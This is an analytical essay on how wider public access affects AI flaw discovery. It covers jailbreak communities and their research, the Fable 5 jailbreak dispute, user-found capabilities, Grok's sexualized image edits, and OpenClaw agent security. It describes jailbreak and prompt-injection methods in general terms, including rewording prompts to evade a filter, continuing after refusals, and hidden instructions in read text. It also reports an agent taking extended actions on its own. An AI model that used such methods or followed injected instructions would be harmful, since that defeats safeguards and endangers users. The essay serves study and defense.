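Suppose that people who would report a certain flaw find it at a rate of *r* times a day, people who would misuse it find it *m* times a day, and the fix delay is *d* days. The flaw is then open for 1/*r* + *d* days on average, and the expected number of misuse finds before repair is

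*m*(1/*r* + *d*)

If *p* is again one in ten million, potential reporters making a million attempts a day will find the flaw every 10 days on average. Potential misusers making a quarter as many attempts will find it every 40 days on average. If the repair takes five days, the expected number of times misusers find the flaw before it is fixed is (10 + 5)/40, or 0.375.

If access widens to *k* times as many users with the same mix of people, both rates rise *k*-fold, and the expected number becomes

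*km*(1/(*kr*) + *d*) = *m*/*r* + *kmd*

As the crowd grows, the *m*/*r* part stays the same, because faster reporting cancels out the extra misusers. The *kmd* part grows, because extra misusers can still find the flaw between the first report and the repair, when extra reporters no longer help.

| Situation | Average days until first report | Days to repair | Expected misuse finds | Chance of at least one |
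|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 5 | 0.375 | 29% |
| Ten times the users | 1 | 5 | 1.5 | 77% |
| Ten times the users, faster repair | 1 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 29% |
| Ten times the reporters, same misusers | 1 | 5 | 0.15 | 14% |

As long as the mix of users stays the same, a larger crowd never reduces the expected number of misuse finds. With ten times the users, the developer has to repair the flaw ten times as fast to keep that number the same. A higher share of reporters could also offset the growth. If repair still takes five days, misusers would have to make up about 5% of the people who find the flaw, instead of 20%, to bring the expected number back to 0.375.

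The last row of the table is the best case for subsidized access. If serious attackers would have paid for the model anyway, and low prices mainly attract harmless users, then cheap access adds reporters without adding misusers. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, give a reason to doubt this. They analyze a game in which a defender decides how much to spend on finding and repairing flaws, then an attacker decides how hard to search. The attacker's chance of finding a flaw first is the attacker's discovery rate divided by both sides' combined rate. In the illustration above, that chance is 20% regardless of the crowd's size or the speed of repair. Faster repair shortens the time an attacker can use a flaw but doesn't directly change who finds it first.

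Repair speed can still affect whether the attacker searches at all. In Majumdar and Chavan's game, the attacker gives up when the defender's discovery rate multiplied by its repair rate reaches a threshold, which is inversely proportional to the cost of searching. The $200 Claude plan can make attempts 40 times cheaper than they are through the API, which would raise the threshold 40-fold. A defense just strong enough to deter attackers paying list price would lose the race to a subscriber 84% of the time. This is an upper limit because it treats computing as the attacker's only cost. A subscription doesn't lower the cost of the attacker's skill or time, and the attacker still risks losing the account.

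### When the assumptions fail

The reporter and misuser calculation assumes that people find the flaw independently and at a steady rate, but data on software flaws suggest that finds tend to bunch together. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) estimated that 12.7% of the flaws in its data had more than one finder. For Chrome and Android, over 60% of the repeat finds came within a month of the original disclosure. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023) studied about 25,000 reports for Chromium, the open-source basis of Chrome, and 6,000 for Firefox, and also found many repeat finds in the first few days, with others spread over a long period afterwards. If misusers' finds bunch in the same way, more of them will fall within the repair period than the calculation predicts.

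Reporters and misusers may also look for different flaws. Atefi and colleagues identified 37 Chromium flaws that attackers had exploited. All of them affected the stable version that most people use, compared with 79% of the flaws that outsiders reported, and a larger share were of high severity. The sample is small, but if reporters needed 100 days instead of 10 to find the kind of flaw that misusers want, the expected number of misuse finds would rise from 0.375 to 2.6.

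On the other hand, a larger number of users does the most harm when a flaw is easy to find and slow to repair, and most flaws may be much harder to find than the one in the example. Only 8.6% of the flaws in stable Chromium had a second finder, even though repairs took 81 days on average. Taken at face value, that means each flaw gets one additional finder every two and a half years. Suppose that reporters find a flaw every 900 days and misusers every 3,600 days, and that repair still takes five days. Ten times as many users would then raise the expected number of misuse finds from 0.251 to only 0.264, because the repair takes up so little of the time the flaw is open.

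The calculation also assumes that misusers don't share what they find. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models software flaws for which each active attacker attracts others. If the number of attackers grows faster than the rate at which defenders discover flaws, it rises faster than the chance that a flaw is still unreported falls. The expected number of exploits is then infinite, however quickly the developer makes repairs. In the illustration above, where reporters need 10 days on average, this happens when the number of attackers grows by more than 10% a day, or doubles about once a week. In practice the supply of attackers runs out, and the expected number stays finite in a second version of the model, in which interest fades. But the average can depend almost entirely on a few flaws that stay hidden for a long time, so a developer who looks at typical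 cases will underestimate the risk.

Cosandal and colleagues also model the queue for repairs. If a team can repair ten flaws a week and receives eight, each flaw takes half a week to fix on average, including waiting time. If the team receives nine and a half, the average rises to two weeks. So when a larger crowd sends in more reports, fixes can take longer just when they need to be faster.

Finally, the calculation treats every repair as complete. If a repair works only half the time, and a failed repair is retried only after a new report, the expected number of misuse finds doubles. Majumdar and Chavan show how much the breadth of a repair matters. Suppose there are 1,000 possible attacks in ten equal families, and testers try one attack at random in each round. To block all the attacks, they need about 7,500 rounds on average if each repair blocks only the attack they tried, but about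 29 if it blocks the whole family.

Repairs also have to last. Majumdar and Chavan point out that further training can weaken a working protection, and that longer conversations and new tools make new attacks possible. If the set of possible attacks grows without limit, a developer may eventually block each attack and still always have at least one open.

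## What jailbreak communities find and how it spreads

A formula that assumes independent attempts fits jailbreakers poorly, because many of them share what they find. They post prompts on Reddit, in invitation-only Discord servers, and on websites that collect prompts. Others then test and reword the prompts.

*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of this activity. It gathered 15,140 prompts from other researchers' collections and from posts made between December 2022 and December 2023 on three Reddit forums, six Discord servers and three websites. Users had labeled 1,405 of the prompts as jailbreaks.

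The study's 131 "jailbreak communities" are groups of similarly worded prompts, not groups of people. The researchers compared the prompts character by character, linked those that were more than half alike, and used an algorithm to divide the resulting network into clusters. Over 90% of the clusters had fewer than nine prompts. A typical small cluster came from two accounts and lasted 42 days. The 11 largest clusters lasted 208 days on average and drew on 24 accounts each.

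### Who takes part, and why

Most contributors are amateurs, and 632 of the 803 accounts that shared a jailbreak did so only once. Only 28 accounts kept sharing jailbreaks for more than 100 days, averaging nine prompts each. The most active one posted 36 in three Discord servers over 250 days, and quickly moved from GPT-3.5 to newer models such as GPT-4 and Google's Bard. These figures exclude people who copied a jailbreak without posting one, who are probably a much larger group.

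The prompts and products give some idea of why people jailbreak models, which can't be inferred from posting counts. According to PiunikaWeb (2025), jailbreaking in 2022 was mostly about getting ChatGPT to tell a joke it shouldn't. Some people want a chatbot without restrictions for its own sake, and one of Shen and colleagues' clusters consists of prompts that tell the model to use profanity in every sentence. Status probably matters too. One of the websites let users vote on how well each prompt worked, and a few jailbreakers have become well known under their online names.

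Other people jailbreak models to make money. By late 2023, some websites were bundling jailbreak prompts with models and offering them as a service. *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a Russian-speaking hacker called Trim who built a commercial hacking tool on jailbroken Claude models.

Some users intend harm to a particular person. In December 2025 WIRED found Reddit users trading ways to turn photos of clothed women into bikini deepfakes. According to The Star (2025), one user posted a picture of a woman in a sari and asked others to undress her, and another supplied the fake. Volunteer testers and abusers can use the same forum and the same prompt, so a developer who reads the forum can't easily tell them apart.

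### From private channels to public ones

In 2023, a new kind of jailbreak usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached prompt-collecting websites an average of 23 days later. Jailbreaks from Discord spread more slowly. One cluster took 109 days to reach the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. The delay was apparently deliberate, since Shen and colleagues found comments in which users asked each other not to repost the prompts in public, where the developer might notice them.

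The way jailbreak prompts spread was already changing during the study. From September 2023 onward, more than 75% of the prompts came from websites, and some new clusters appeared only there.

Reddit has since closed its main jailbreaking forum, r/ChatGPTJailbreak. It had about 13,500 members in Shen and colleagues' data and more than 200,000 followers when Reddit banned it in December 2025, according to the WIRED story summarized in Briefly's *Google's and OpenAI's Chatbots Can Strip Women in Photos Down to Bikinis*. PiunikaWeb reported that members got no warning. The ban removed a place where people exchanged abusive methods and developers could read them for free. If the regulars moved to private servers, developers may now learn of new methods later than before.

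### How well an early repair worked

Shen and colleagues also tested whether OpenAI's updates stopped the jailbreak prompts from working. They had GPT-4 write 390 questions on 13 subjects restricted by OpenAI's usage policy, then asked three versions of GPT-3.5 each question, first with no jailbreak and then with 55 prompts from the 11 largest clusters.

| GPT-3.5 version (2023) | Answered with no jailbreak | Average with a jailbreak | With the best jailbreak |
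|---|---|---|---|
| March | 41% | 69% | almost 100% |
| June | 41% | 67% | almost 100% |
| November | 42% | 10% | 48% |

The model answered many questions without a jailbreak because several of the subjects, such as legal opinions and political lobbying, were fairly tame. On illegal activity, the March version answered 5% of the questions without a jailbreak and 52% with one.

In November, the model was much less likely to answer a question with a jailbreak prompt than without one. It also refused to add one and one when given jailbreak prompts that had stopped working. OpenAI had apparently added a safeguard that recognized known prompts, whatever the question. The researchers easily got around it by altering a tenth of the words in the most effective prompts, which raised the best success rate from 48% to 86%.

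The oldest of the large clusters dates from January 2023, so its prompts circulated for about ten months before a version of GPT-3.5 resisted most of them. The 23 days they took to reach the websites were a small part of that time.

### Community jailbreaks against newer models

*PrompTrend* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise with commercial models from 2024 and 2025. Between January and May 2025, its software searched Reddit, Discord, X, the code-sharing site GitHub and several security forums. The software selected posts using 127 keywords, and a language model then filtered them for relevance. Removing unreadable files and near-duplicates left 198 prompts. Of these, 85 (42.9%) came from Discord, 62 from Reddit, 36 from GitHub and 15 from the security forums.

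The paper describes the Discord prompts as "first-seen" there, but the researchers took only a single snapshot, so they can't show that any prompt appeared on Discord before anywhere else. The share also depends on which servers the software could enter.

The researchers rewrote each prompt in 71 ways and sent the results to nine models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Only 2.0% of the attempts produced harmful content. The rate ranged from 0.6% for GPT-4.5 to 4.1% for Claude 4 Sonnet. Prompts from Discord succeeded most often, at 2.8%. No prompt scored above 47 on the researchers' own 100-point risk scale, where 67 counts as high risk.

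A 2% success rate can still be a problem for the developer, because an attacker needs only one success. The 198 prompts and 71 rewrites make about 14,000 combinations. At the measured rates, roughly 84 of these worked on GPT-4.5 and 580 on Claude 4 Sonnet, although many were presumably variants of one another. The 2% may also be too low, since Gasmi and colleagues put another 45% of responses in a middle category that includes partial compliance. In a smaller set of tests they used to check their risk scale, prompts succeeded 11% to 17% of the time, which is hard to reconcile with the main result.

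Jailbreaks also seem to transfer between models less well than they used to. In 2023, five prompts worked more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In the 2025 tests, only about 12 of the 71 kinds of rewriting worked more than 2% of the time on both companies' models. The two studies used different questions and scoring, so the size of the change is uncertain.

Gasmi and colleagues collected only English-language material from public channels. They found none of the most serious jailbreaks and suspect this is because those stay in private or criminal hands, but they can't confirm this from their data.

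### Is there a ceiling on what crowds invent?

A much larger study, also from July 2025, suggests that ordinary users have limited ability to invent jailbreaks. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) combined six public collections containing 2.2 million conversations. Nearly 90% came from two collections of general chatbot use. The rest included sessions from AI hacking events at the DEF CON security conference and chats that people chose to share.

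The researchers used software to score text for toxicity from 0 to 1. They counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak if both the user and the chatbot scored at least 0.5, and as a failed one if only the user did. This gave 36,288 successes and 73,941 failures. They drew a balanced sample of about 104,000 conversations and measured the users' messages in 12 ways, including length, variety of vocabulary, readability and how far a compression program could shrink the text.

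Jailbreaks and ordinary chats were nearly indistinguishable on most measures. They differed most in length, but a message from a successful jailbreak would be longer than one from an ordinary chat only about 60% of the time. In the collection with the best dates, users' messages did not become more complex over time, while the chatbot's answers became less toxic in June 2023 and mostly stayed that way. Creo and colleagues conclude that users are "stuck" at a level of complexity and that developers can realistically catch up with them.

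That conclusion depends heavily on what counts as a jailbreak. Toxicity doesn't measure whether an answer gave anyone a dangerous ability. A comic story in which a user and a chatbot trade insults would count as a successful jailbreak, while a polite request for help with a nerve agent, answered calmly and accurately, would count as an ordinary conversation. The most dangerous jailbreaks could therefore be in the comparison group.

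The 12 measures also describe a prompt's text rather than the idea behind it, which can be new even if the prompt is short and plainly worded, or old even if padding makes the prompt long. Shen and colleagues found that jailbreak prompts were on average one and a half times as long as other prompts and grew longer when OpenAI updated ChatGPT. But longer jailbreaks were not reliably more successful. More recently, Penn Today's *How basic persuasion can bypass AI safeguards* described Wharton School research suggesting that many of the tactics that persuade people may also work on models.

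Users can sometimes get potentially harmful help without a trick, just by asking in simple language. Hussain (2026), in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, tested ChatGPT's public website between March and May 2026 with requests for help in spying on people. ChatGPT gave substantive guidance in response to 33 of 55 plain requests (60%). Hussain developed the requests by trial and error and included some that could pass for ordinary technical work, so this rate doesn't estimate how often ChatGPT helps with surveillance in general.

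The statistical argument for a ceiling is also weak. Creo and colleagues found that none of their measures followed a power law, a distribution in which extreme values are relatively common, and they take this as a sign of natural limits. But the exponential and lognormal distributions they tested as alternatives have no upper limit either. Extreme values are rarer in these distributions, but a large enough crowd will still produce some.

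Most of the conversations date from 2023 and 2024, when people typed nearly all their prompts themselves, so a limit on what people will type may not apply to someone who has AI agents write and test prompts. Creo and colleagues call the balance fragile and warn that ordinary users could copy a more sophisticated jailbreak once a researcher had published it. They have shown that the typical user isn't writing more elaborate messages, but the risk from a crowd depends much more on its few most inventive members and on how many people copy them.

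### Pliny the Liberator and Claude Fable 5

The best-known of these inventive members goes by Pliny the Liberator. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with safeguards meant to keep the public from using its abilities in hacking and biological weapons. Soon after, Pliny claimed on X to have "liberated" the model with the help of several AI agents, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Pliny posted screenshots of answers about hacking, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation, along with what were supposedly the model's hidden instructions.

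Anthropic told SecurityWeek that this was not a jailbreak of Fable 5's safety systems. In its view, Pliny had got the model to continue after a refusal, a long-standing weakness of nearly all language models. The strongest protections are separate classifiers, which keep working even when the model complies. Anthropic also said that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the others contained only general information from public sources. A wider review of recent usage found no sign that anyone had got dangerous content past the safeguards.

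Part of this dispute is about what counts as a jailbreak. Getting past a refusal is a jailbreak in the usual sense, and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) treated the restriction as broken. Anthropic was using a narrower definition, under which a jailbreak has to defeat the classifiers and provide serious help. Three weeks after the release, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) described the jailbreaks reported by then as minor and said that nobody had found a universal one.

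The factual question is harder for outsiders to settle. Fable 5 passes sensitive requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so an answer in a Fable 5 session may well have come from Opus. That makes Anthropic's account plausible, but only Anthropic could check the logs, and it had an obvious interest in the result. Pliny's screenshots also don't show whether an expert would learn anything from the answers.

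According to Anthropic, a report by researchers at Amazon led to the government's recall of Fable 5 on June 12. Many people had assumed that the cause was Pliny's post, which drew more attention, and 0DIN, a company that makes a scanner for known jailbreaks, attributed the recall to it in an analysis.

In July 2026 Pliny claimed to have a universal jailbreak and withheld it from the public to disclose it to the developer. If the claim was true, this gave the developer a head start that the June post had not.

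### What reaches the developer

Communities produce new wordings much faster than new kinds of attack. In Hussain's tests, ChatGPT often refused the well-known phrases that Shen and colleagues had cataloged in 2023. But when Hussain used five general strategies from earlier research in new prompts, 40 of 55 got substantive guidance. More than half of the plain requests also worked, so the strategies don't explain all of these successes, but the old methods were clearly still usable.

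0DIN got a similar result with its catalog of known jailbreaks. It found that 130 worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5, although the recall cut the Fable 5 test short. The decline suggests that Anthropic got better at blocking known jailbreaks, but it can't show how a model would handle a new class of attack.

Many variants of a jailbreak help a developer check whether a repair covers a whole family of attacks or only the reported example. OpenAI's November 2023 safeguard would have failed such a check. Variants can be just as useful to attackers. In June 2026, AI security researchers found that a prompt that made ChatGPT produce gory and sexualized images still worked after small changes, according to the BBC report carried in Capital FM's *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*.

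Popularity is a poor guide to which variants matter. Shen and colleagues tested 129 prompts from the smaller clusters and found 16 that worked more than 95% of the time on the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5. Eight of the 16 came from Discord and only two from Reddit. Three prompts from small clusters still worked more than 80% of the time after the November update. A company that collects only the most popular public jailbreaks, for example to train its detectors, would miss many of these prompts.

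Reporting is voluntary, and people who do report may hear nothing back. Shen and colleagues sent their results to four model makers, and only one, the research group LMSYS, had acknowledged them when they submitted their paper. Anthropic has since opened a channel for reports of hacking-related jailbreaks in Fable 5. But in December 2026, according to iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a security researcher complained that the company was not answering his emails and that jailbreaks he and colleagues from the Software Engineering Institute had described in July still worked. This is only his side's account, but if it is accurate, those jailbreaks had gone unfixed for more than four months, and more reporters would not have shortened the delay.

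## Capabilities found by ordinary users and agent builders

Much of what users discover about AI models requires no jailbreak. Some important discoveries came from people who reworded a harmless request or uploaded a holiday photo.

### Step-by-step reasoning in GPT-3

OpenAI announced the language model GPT-3 in May 2020 and let selected people try it through a test version of its API. Others used it through AI Dungeon, a text adventure game in which the player types an action and the model writes what happens next. GPT-3 failed most simple multiplication problems, as OpenAI's paper had reported. Gwern, in *NN Inner Monologue*, says that early users of the API and the game discovered in July 2020 that GPT-3 began to get the answers right when they set up a dialogue in which a fictional character worked through the problem one step at a time.

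Gwern, a pseudonymous writer who tested GPT-3 that summer, explains that GPT-3 could keep intermediate results only in the text it had already written, so an immediate answer was a guess. If a problem has *n* steps and the model gets each one right with probability *p*, it solves the whole problem with probability *p*ⁿ. Writing out the steps makes each one easier, which raises *p*. For a five-step problem, raising *p* from 90% to 99% raises the chance of solving it from 59% to 95%. Gwern estimates that matching the improvement from writing out the steps through size alone might take a model more than ten times as large.

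Zachary Robertson described one of these experiments in a forum post, *you can probably amplify gpt3 directly*. Robertson used AI Dungeon to make GPT-3 add up a list of numbers, with one session picking out the next number and another keeping the running total. Robertson wrote that anyone patient could reproduce this in about an hour. One reader tried, got a muddled answer and asked if there was a tutorial. Robertson replied that the reader might have given up too quickly. Both had tried the same problem on the same model, but only Robertson would have reported that it could add up the list.

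Another commenter worried that the most impressive demonstrations would be the ones that best hid how much of the work a person had done in the prompt. That is a fair criticism of Robertson's example, because Robertson had split up the task. It applies much less to a version researchers published in 2022, which adds only the words "Let's think step by step" and so gives no hint about the particular problem. This raised GPT-3's score on one set of math word problems from 18% to 79%, according to OpenAI's *Techniques to improve reliability* (2022).

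### From game players to research papers

The idea first spread informally. In *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (2021), Reynolds and McDonell credit Robertson and the Twitter user KaryoKleptid, who had used AI Dungeon to make GPT-3 work through math problems and check possible answers one by one. They note that people mostly shared such techniques on blogs and social media, in too many places for anyone to collect them all. In *How 4chan Gamers Accidentally Invented AI "Reasoning"* (2026), Reisner credits players on the message board 4chan.

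Gwern says several research groups later rediscovered the technique. The best-known paper came from Google in January 2022, 18 months after the players found it. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) gave Google's PaLM model eight worked examples that showed the reasoning as well as the answer. PaLM then set a record on a standard test of math word problems, beating a version of GPT-3 that had extra training for the task.

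By September 2022, 26 months after the discovery, OpenAI was recommending the technique to its customers. Its guide credited the 2022 papers and did not mention the players. OpenAI's staff may well have known about the technique much earlier, since GPT-3 enthusiasts had discussed it widely.

In *Chain-of-thought reasoning*, Matuschak treats the episode as a case study in AI risk. He counts 19 months between the GPT-3 paper and Google's, and suggests that it may not be possible to evaluate a model's abilities reliably before release. OpenAI's tests still missed the ability, so the players' role doesn't strengthen the case for testing before release. It does make learning from users look much more useful, because a developer who followed the right forums could have known about the ability within about two months.

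OpenAI had underestimated GPT-3 in other ways too. Reynolds and McDonell repeated its test of French-to-English translation on a mid-sized version of the model. With OpenAI's format and no examples, the model scored 18.7 on BLEU, a measure of how closely a translation matches a human one. When they wrote only the names of the two languages, each followed by a colon, the score rose to 33.3, higher than the 27.9 they got with OpenAI's format and ten examples. They tested only this task in detail, for lack of time and money, but Gwern describes a similar case in which better prompts brought GPT-3 above 70% on a test of word meanings where OpenAI had reported a score below chance.

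Users also found applications that nobody seems to have planned. Sharif Shameem got GPT-3 to write working web-page code from descriptions, such as a request for five buttons with random colors. This extended a known ability, since OpenAI's launch page had already advertised code completion. Gwern's general rule is that sampling "can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence."

### Photo location in o3

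OpenAI has since trained its reasoning models to work in steps without being told to. OpenAI says o3 can write a long chain of thought before answering, and crop or transform images as it reasons. These abilities probably helped it with the photographs that users gave it in April 2025.

The craze for using o3 to locate photos spread through individual demonstrations. Astral Codex Ten's *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius* recounts that the journalist Kelsey Piper gave o3 a picture of a beach, and it correctly named Marina State Beach in Monterey, California. Sam Patterson then played o3 in five rounds of GeoGuessr, a game in which players guess where a street-level picture was taken. Patterson was ranked just below the game's top division. Willison (2025), in *o3 Beats a Master-Level Geoguessr Player*, reports that o3 made the better guess in only two rounds but won on points because those two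 guesses were much closer. Patterson also planted false coordinates in the image files, and o3 detected that they did not match the scenery.

OpenAI had known about a weaker form of the ability for at least a year and a half. Its *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), which covers the company's first widely available GPT-4 model that could read images, describes tests of whether the model could tell where a photo was taken, and warns that people could use this ability to find someone who did not want to be found. OpenAI considered the risk limited because the model usually could not narrow the location down further than a city. More than a thousand outside testers had used the model for three months before its release, and they often asked questions such as "where is this?"

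Users discovered, or at least publicized, how precise OpenAI's models had become at locating photographs, though they were not the first to find that the models could do it. OpenAI's 2023 assessment relied on a limit in the models' ability that later models exceeded, and the o3 system card did not revisit the assessment. A developer can avoid this oversight by repeating old tests on every new model, including tests that an earlier model passed because it was not capable enough to be dangerous.

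OpenAI responded to journalists within days, and soon treated the ability as a selling point. On May 20, 2025, its national security lead, Katrina Mulligan, demonstrated it to intelligence specialists, according to Via Satellite's *OpenAI Demos Geospatial Capabilities of New Reasoning Models* (2025). o3 recognized Australia's Simpson Desert from above and placed a street scene in a particular district in Bulgaria. It also used the kind of rabbit and the grass in a NASA photograph to work out that the picture was taken at Cape Canaveral. Mulligan called the change from the earlier o1 model a "major capability jump" and said OpenAI was still in the very early stages of working out what the models could do. A company chooses what it demonstrates, and the NASA photograph could easily have been in o3's training data.

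More systematic tests support the users' impression. *Doxing via the Lens* (2025) tested 13 advanced models on pictures, including selfies taken in private places, and most of the models located them better than untrained people did. *Not Where You Think* (2026), published a year and a half after the craze, excluded famous landmarks, direct location clues and the data cameras store in image files. It still found that reasoning models made locating photos practical on a large scale.

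A developer could hardly remove an ability that relies on general knowledge of geography, but it could train a model to decline when a picture seems to show someone's home. *Doxing via the Lens* found that the models often used privacy-sensitive clues and had no built-in mechanism to limit this.

### Grok and the spread of an easy misuse

Users of Grok revealed almost nothing new about what AI models can do but caused far more harm. Grok is the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI and is available inside the social network X. In late December 2025, X made it easy to edit posted pictures with Grok, and many users asked it to show women in bikinis or more revealing clothes.

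The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated in January 2026 that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualized images in the 11 days from December 29, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. It based the estimate on a random sample of 20,000 of Grok's images. The New York Times estimated that Grok had produced 1.8 million sexualized images of women in nine days. The center's figure includes images of people in swimwear and does not separate edits of real photographs from invented scenes, so it is not a count of people undressed without their consent.

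X restricted Grok's image tools on its network to paying subscribers on January 9. On January 14, it said it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. Reuters reported in February that Grok still sometimes produced sexualized images when the agency's reporters tested it with photographs of themselves and one another.

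People had been able to make sexual deepfakes for years, but *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) traces the main change to August 2022, when Stability AI released the weights of its Stable Diffusion image generator with a filter that users could switch off. A month later, a tool called DreamBooth let people adapt such a model to a particular person using three to five pictures. Developers then built "nudifier" applications for people with no technical skill. The main US hotline for child sexual exploitation received 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024, although these also cover other material, such as grooming guides.

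Grok removed most of the remaining effort. Its users did not have to find a shady website, and the victims' photographs were often already on X. They often just had to ask, while Reddit users who wanted bikini deepfakes from Google's and OpenAI's chatbots that December traded prompts to get around the refusals.

More users did not help xAI find the problem sooner. Many of the requests and results were public posts on a network with the same owner, so the company could have seen the pattern almost immediately, and further requests only added victims. The 16 days between the start of the center's count and the January 14 announcement were mostly a delay in deciding and acting.

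Hosting a model helps a company prevent this only if the company uses the controls that hosting allows. Kamachee and colleagues point out that OpenAI kept its DALL-E 2 image generator on its own servers in 2022, filtered sexual material out of the training data, and checked both prompts and generated images. Researchers sometimes got past the filters, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used DALL-E 2 to make sexual images of particular people on a large scale. They argue that obstacles can reduce harm even when determined users can get around them.

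### What OpenClaw added to existing models

A harness can make a model much more useful without changing the model. The developer Peter Steinberger released the harness now called OpenClaw in November 2025, and it became very popular in late January 2026. According to *Agents Unleashed* (2026), from the online education company DeepLearning.AI, OpenClaw runs on the user's own computer or a rented one and sends requests to a model the user chooses. The defaults were Anthropic's Claude Opus and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, but users could also choose models from OpenAI, Google and several Chinese companies.

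OpenClaw gives a model tools, memory and a schedule. The agent can read and write files, run commands, browse the web and use any online service with an API. It keeps notes about its owner, its own identity and its rules in plain text files, which it can edit. Another file sets when it wakes up and checks for things to do. The owner gives it instructions through an ordinary messaging app.

One user told an OpenClaw agent to build other agents. Within a week, the user said, the agent had registered a phone number, connected itself to a voice service and waited until morning to call. The model could probably have done each of these steps before OpenClaw, since they mostly involve writing short programs for online services. OpenClaw gave it permission, and enough time and memory to carry out the steps in order. The user is the only source for this story and may have given the agent more help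 than the story suggests.

OpenClaw's users share their work as "skills", packages of instructions and code that teach an agent a task. The software came with dozens, for jobs such as sending email and controlling the lights, and users could add others from a public directory called ClawHub. Methods spread much faster this way. An OpenClaw user can install somebody else's working method with one command, whereas Robertson's reader in 2020 couldn't repeat the result even with the original prompts.

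Estimates of how many people used OpenClaw vary widely. *Agents Unleashed* mentions millions of installations within days. The law firm Baker Botts (2026) wrote that over 100,000 people had given the software full control of their computers, but its source is a count of 108,310 GitHub "stars", which are closer to bookmarks. If there were millions of installations, most probably did not last, given the estimate of 135,000 running copies in April, when Anthropic stopped subscribers from using their plans for outside agents.

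### Flaws in the software

Security researchers soon found serious problems, most of which had little to do with what the models could do. At the end of January 2026, the internet-scanning company Censys counted more than 21,000 OpenClaw installations that anyone could reach over the internet. This doesn't mean anyone had broken into them, but they often held credentials for their owners' email and other accounts. According to Baker Botts, the security company Snyk found open administration pages, as well as passwords and keys stored in unencrypted files. These mistakes would be just as dangerous with a much weaker model or no AI at all.

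The skills were another weak point. In February, the security company Koi looked for deliberate attacks in 2,857 skills on ClawHub and judged 341 of them, or about 12%, to be malicious. Some skills in the directory were designed to steal data. Baker Botts cites a broader scan as evidence about ClawHub, in which the networking company Cisco found at least one vulnerability in 26% of 31,000 agent skills. But most of those skills must have come from elsewhere, because ClawHub had only hundreds or thousands at the time, and a vulnerability is usually a mistake rather than an attack.

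Prompt injection is harder to classify. An attacker hides instructions in a web page, message or post, and an agent that reads the text follows them. The weakness is in the model, which can't reliably tell its owner's instructions from other text. In a chat window, the result may be only a strange answer. But the harness lets the model act on what it reads, so an attacker can use the same weakness to steal files.

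### Who was writing on Moltbook

Matt Schlicht, a technology entrepreneur, launched Moltbook on January 28, 2026, as a discussion site for OpenClaw agents. Once an agent joined, it checked the site every four hours to read and reply to posts. By the end of the first week, owners had registered more than a million agents. Posts about consciousness, religion and secret languages attracted a great deal of attention.

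The number of agents is a poor guide to the number of people involved. The security company Wiz reported in February that a badly configured database had exposed 1.5 million access keys, along with email addresses and private messages. According to the data, about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each. Anyone with a leaked key could also post under an agent's name.

People could also do that without stealing a key. Tenable's *I pretended to be an AI agent on Moltbook* (2026) describes how a researcher at the security company used Claude Code to write a small program for posting to the site, then registered several accounts without anyone objecting. The first three replies were all spam, including an invitation to join a church by running an installation command. The researcher also tried to get agents to run commands and reveal details about their computers, with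 little success. Some replies to interview questions seemed genuine, and a few revealed details about the agents' owners.

These results undermine Baker Botts' claims that only agents could post on the site and that one of them had founded a religion, Crustafarianism, on its own. A human could have written the posts. Even if an agent wrote them, its owner may have told it to start a religion or described it as a prophet in its memory files. Showing that the agent acted without prompting would require its instructions, its memory files and a record of what it did, and a post on the site contains none of these.

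To become a prophet of the religion, an agent had to run a script that changed its own configuration files. Baker Botts points out that a malicious script could spread the same way, whoever had written the invitation. Tenable's researcher saw no sign of attackers taking over agents in bulk, but noted that projects advertised on Moltbook had contained malware.

Steinberger joined OpenAI in February 2026, with a plan to move OpenClaw to an independent foundation, and Meta bought Moltbook in March. *Agents Unleashed* reported early on that the developers had fixed some of the security flaws. By then the experiment had shown that many people wanted an always-on agent and would accept considerable risk to have one.

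### Two flaws in PHP

Outside users can also use capable models to protect people. In autumn 2026, security researchers used OpenAI and Google models to audit PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites. They found and reported two critical flaws, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026), and PHP's developers released emergency fixes on October 21.

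News of the flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers using AI would exploit them before they were fixed. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) describes how the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. By October 26, attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026).

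A flaw like this is harder to fix than one in a hosted model. An AI company can change a safety classifier on its own servers, and every user gets the new version at once. PHP's developers could only publish a fix, which each website's operators then had to install. Until they did, attackers could use the fix to see which code had been wrong. The leak made this worse because attackers then knew there was a flaw to look for, which removes much of the advantage of a reporter finding it first.

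As of October 26, the outcome was still encouraging, though five days is a short time and some of the largest sites had protected themselves by restricting access. The auditors' main contribution was to start the repair. If attackers had used the same models to find the flaws first, website owners might have learned about them only from the attacks.

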